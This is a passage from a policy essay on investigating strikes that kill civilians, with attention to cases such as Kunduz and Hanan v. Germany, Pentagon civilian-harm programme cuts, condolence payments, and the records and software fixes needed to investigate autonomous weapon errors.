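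Israel appointed a commission, led by a retired Supreme Court judge, to examine a 2002 bombing that had killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and more than a dozen civilians. In 2011, almost nine years after the bombing, the commission concluded that the harm had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence and recommended no prosecutions. Its findings came far too late to help anyone planning the next few hundred strikes.

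Independent inquiry also becomes much harder as the number of targets grows. The US campaign against Iran struck more than 400 targets a day. If 1% of those strikes raised serious doubts, four new inquiries would begin every day. If each took about six weeks, as the Kabul inquiry did, about 170 would be open at once. An army that uses software to choose more targets would need more investigators, or would have to leave more deaths unexplained.

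In a case about an earlier attack near Kunduz, the European Court of Human Rights also considered what an investigation requires. In September 2009 a German colonel called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The strike killed or injured around a hundred civilians, according to Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*. The dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because they accepted that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present.

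In *Hanan v. Germany*, decided in February 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that the European Convention on Human Rights required Germany to investigate the deaths even though they occurred in Afghanistan. This was because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops, and both international humanitarian law and German law already required an investigation. Hanan had complained that the investigation was inadequate, so the court then considered whether it had been independent and prompt, whether relatives could take part, and whether the public could scrutinise it.

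The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation in Germany's investigation of the Kunduz attack, according to the court's summary in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that campaigns on such cases, was disappointed but considered the ruling important for military operations abroad (*European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility*, 2021).

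The ruling entitles families in comparable cases to a proper investigation but not to a conviction. It requires investigators to establish the facts reliably enough to judge whether the force was lawful. A European army that sent an autonomous weapon into the valley and then deleted the software version it had used might struggle to meet that standard. But the ruling depends on the link between Germany and the deaths, and it does not bind the United States.

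### The American policy on civilian harm

According to Just Security, the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, after press reports of botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan contained 133 actions for the armed forces to complete by the end of September 2025. It placed specialists in the regional commands and provided for a shared database of incidents. It also called for "red teams" to challenge target identifications, much as Said had recommended after Kabul.

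A December 2023 instruction turned much of this into standing policy. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that the instruction required the military to assess whether reports of harm were more likely than not to be true, and to publish information every quarter. Commanders could respond with an acknowledgement, a payment, medical care, repairs or a memorial, consulting the people affected where practicable. Earlier policy had limited condolence payments to "friendly" civilians and treated them as a tool against insurgents.

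The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives. Progress had been slow even before the change of administration. Hiring took too long, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for the individual actions until December 2024.

Officials then proposed abolishing or shrinking the programme. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the Army had stopped funding the database and the red-team instructors, and many specialists had left. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. CENTCOM had said its team needed at least nine people to function, but it kept one. The entire effort had cost an estimated $80 million a year.

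Hegseth had asked senior commanders early in 2025 whether to cut the programme. None wanted to abolish it, but nine accepted a 65% staff cut as the best of the three options offered. CENTCOM warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification" about a year before the attack on the school in Minab. It also told Hegseth's staff that the programme made its forces more lethal.

Two federal laws still require the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told The Intercept (2026) that the report made the violation clear, a stronger claim than the inspector general made. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

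*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help by finding relevant documents for a person to read. But if staff use it to judge which reports are credible, it may repeat the targeting staff's mistake, because both would probably rely on the same military records.

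The Pentagon still counts some civilian deaths. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that leaves out its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). In April 2026 its policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments, according to Defense One. The Pentagon appears not to have announced a decision by early December. In September a group of allies met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians, but the United States, which had co-founded the effort, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

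### What a payment admits

A state owes reparation when it breaks international law. A condolence payment expresses sympathy, and a military can make one after a lawful strike without admitting fault. Such a payment could be the only money available to the lorry driver's family, because a court might accept that the commander had made a reasonable mistake. Thompson and colleagues point out that condolence payments were meant to supplement reparation but often replace it, because armed forces rarely admit acting unlawfully.

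American law on foreign claims covers accidents such as a crash with an army lorry but excludes combat, so payments for combat deaths are largely at the military's discretion. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. In 1996 it had agreed to pay $61.8 million over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, or more than $200,000 for each victim. It admitted no liability in either case, but Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner, while the families in Kunduz had no comparable way to press their claims.

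Germany likewise made $5,000 payments to families after the tanker bombing without accepting a legal duty to pay. Hanan sued for compensation, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in October 2016, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany*. Britain has paid £32 million in more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of less than £5,000 each. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that it had offered compensation and a formal apology for an air strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier.

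If an army leaves liability aside, it can pay before anyone has agreed on what went wrong. A family that has lost its income may need the money long before an inquiry ends. But the payment may also close the case before the family learns why the driver died or the army learns which other lorries its weapons might attack.

### The records an investigator would need

After the Kabul strike, Said could interview the people who had chosen the target. Software can't explain itself under questioning, so what investigators can learn about its part in a strike depends on what the army has kept. For the strike in the valley they would need:

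- the exact software the weapon ran, including the target profile, the recognition threshold and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the original sensor data, including images of vehicles that the weapon passed without attacking;
- the times, positions, commands and state of the communications link;
- whatever the supervisor's screen showed;
- the commander's intelligence, instructions and reasons, and any test results or warnings the commander had received.

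With the exact software and the original images, investigators can check whether they get the same score of 0.93, then repeat the test with the pipes edited out. A later version might give the lorry a score of 0.4, but that would show only that the problem no longer occurs with that picture. Images of other lorries allow a comparison. If the weapon ignored six loaded with timber and attacked the one with pipes, investigators have a much better idea of what to test.

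A loitering munition destroys its own records when it explodes, so it has to transmit them before impact. An hour of video at five megabits per second is about 2.25 gigabytes, so a smaller record is more practical. Over a link that carries one megabit per second, a 200-kilobyte image takes under two seconds to send, and the score, position and software version add almost nothing to that. The launch unit can keep a copy of the software and settings. If jamming has cut the link, the final images may be lost, and an army that uses these weapons under jamming should expect to be unable to explain some strikes. A recorder built to survive the explosion would help, but it would add cost and weight to a weapon that armies want to keep cheap.

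Investigators also have to know that nobody has altered the records. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. If the army sent the hashes to an outside inspector within an hour of the strike, the inspector could later confirm that the files hadn't changed since then, without having held any secret images in the meantime. The method can't reveal whether someone falsified a file before calculating its hash, or left a file out.

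The records may have to last for many years. Hanan's case took more than eleven years from the bombing to the European judgment. An army that updated its software every two weeks would produce about 260 versions in a decade. Storing them would be much easier than keeping the old hardware or an accurate simulation of it. Investigators may need one or the other to run the software as it ran in the weapon.

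### Fixing every copy

If the inquiry finds that pipes confuse the software, the army has to deal with every weapon that shares the fault. Some will be in storage, some with units at the front and some perhaps already in the air. If 2% of 200 daily engagements are wrongful, as in the earlier example, the army should expect four wrongful engagements a day. An update that removes the fault and reaches the weapons responsible for 90% of engagements would cut this to 0.4 a day, still about 12 a month.

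An order to stop using the weapons where there are civilian lorries could reach units much faster than new software, but it depends on people following it. The software could also prevent the weapon from arming without a recent authorisation, so that copies the army could not reach would eventually stop working. Soldiers would reasonably worry about their weapons stopping during a battle. A warning several days ahead, with a logged emergency override, might be an acceptable compromise.

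Aviation regulators faced a similar choice after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had contributed to the crash. The US regulator reminded pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 the same software contributed to a second crash, which killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days. New instructions for operators may not be enough once a crash has exposed a fault in software that a whole fleet shares.

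Aviation regulators can warn every airline that flies a particular model. An autonomous weapon may have been sold to several countries, but the duty to investigate in the UN draft requires only internal mechanisms. An exporter could write a duty to share safety warnings into its contracts, but some customers might modify the software or fall out with the seller, and no one could reach captured copies.

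Engineers must also be careful about what they count as a fix. Adding pictures of pipes to the training data may not stop the software from mistaking scaffolding poles for launchers, and it may cause the weapon to miss real launchers. No software update would correct a false database entry like the one at Minab.

### Secrecy and internal review

Armies have good reasons to investigate their own strikes. Their investigators understand the weapons, hold the necessary clearances and can often reach witnesses before memories fade. Witnesses may also speak more openly if nobody can use their statements to punish them. The US Air Force therefore separates its safety inquiries into aircraft accidents from its legal ones and keeps what witnesses tell the safety inquiries confidential. A similar safety inquiry would probably be the quickest way to find the fault with the pipes and warn other units.

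The case for secrecy is also stronger for software than for many human mistakes. If an enemy learned that the weapon misclassified pipes as launch tubes, it could send lorries full of pipes to waste the army's munitions, at great risk to the drivers. Publishing the recognition threshold or the model's weights would help the enemy design better disguises.

The army could still tell the family when and where the strike happened, that the driver was a civilian and that software had misidentified his vehicle. Inspectors or judges with security clearance could examine the full records. Engineers from the manufacturer could help them, although the company would have an interest in blaming the operator. Once the army had corrected all the weapons it could reach, it could publish more, because the details of the fault would be less useful to an enemy. The redacted Kunduz report, released while the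 war in Afghanistan was still going on, explained in detail what went wrong.

Internal review is least reliable when the army has already defended the strike in public, as the Pentagon had in Kabul. An investigator from outside the chain of command helps, but the help is limited if the investigator can't compel changes. The DoD Inspector General could examine the civilian harm programme, publish its criticism and recommend changes, but the Pentagon could still decline to make them. An outside reviewer who found the fault in the valley weapon would need the power to suspend the software, or at least to make a named official explain in writing why the army was still using it.
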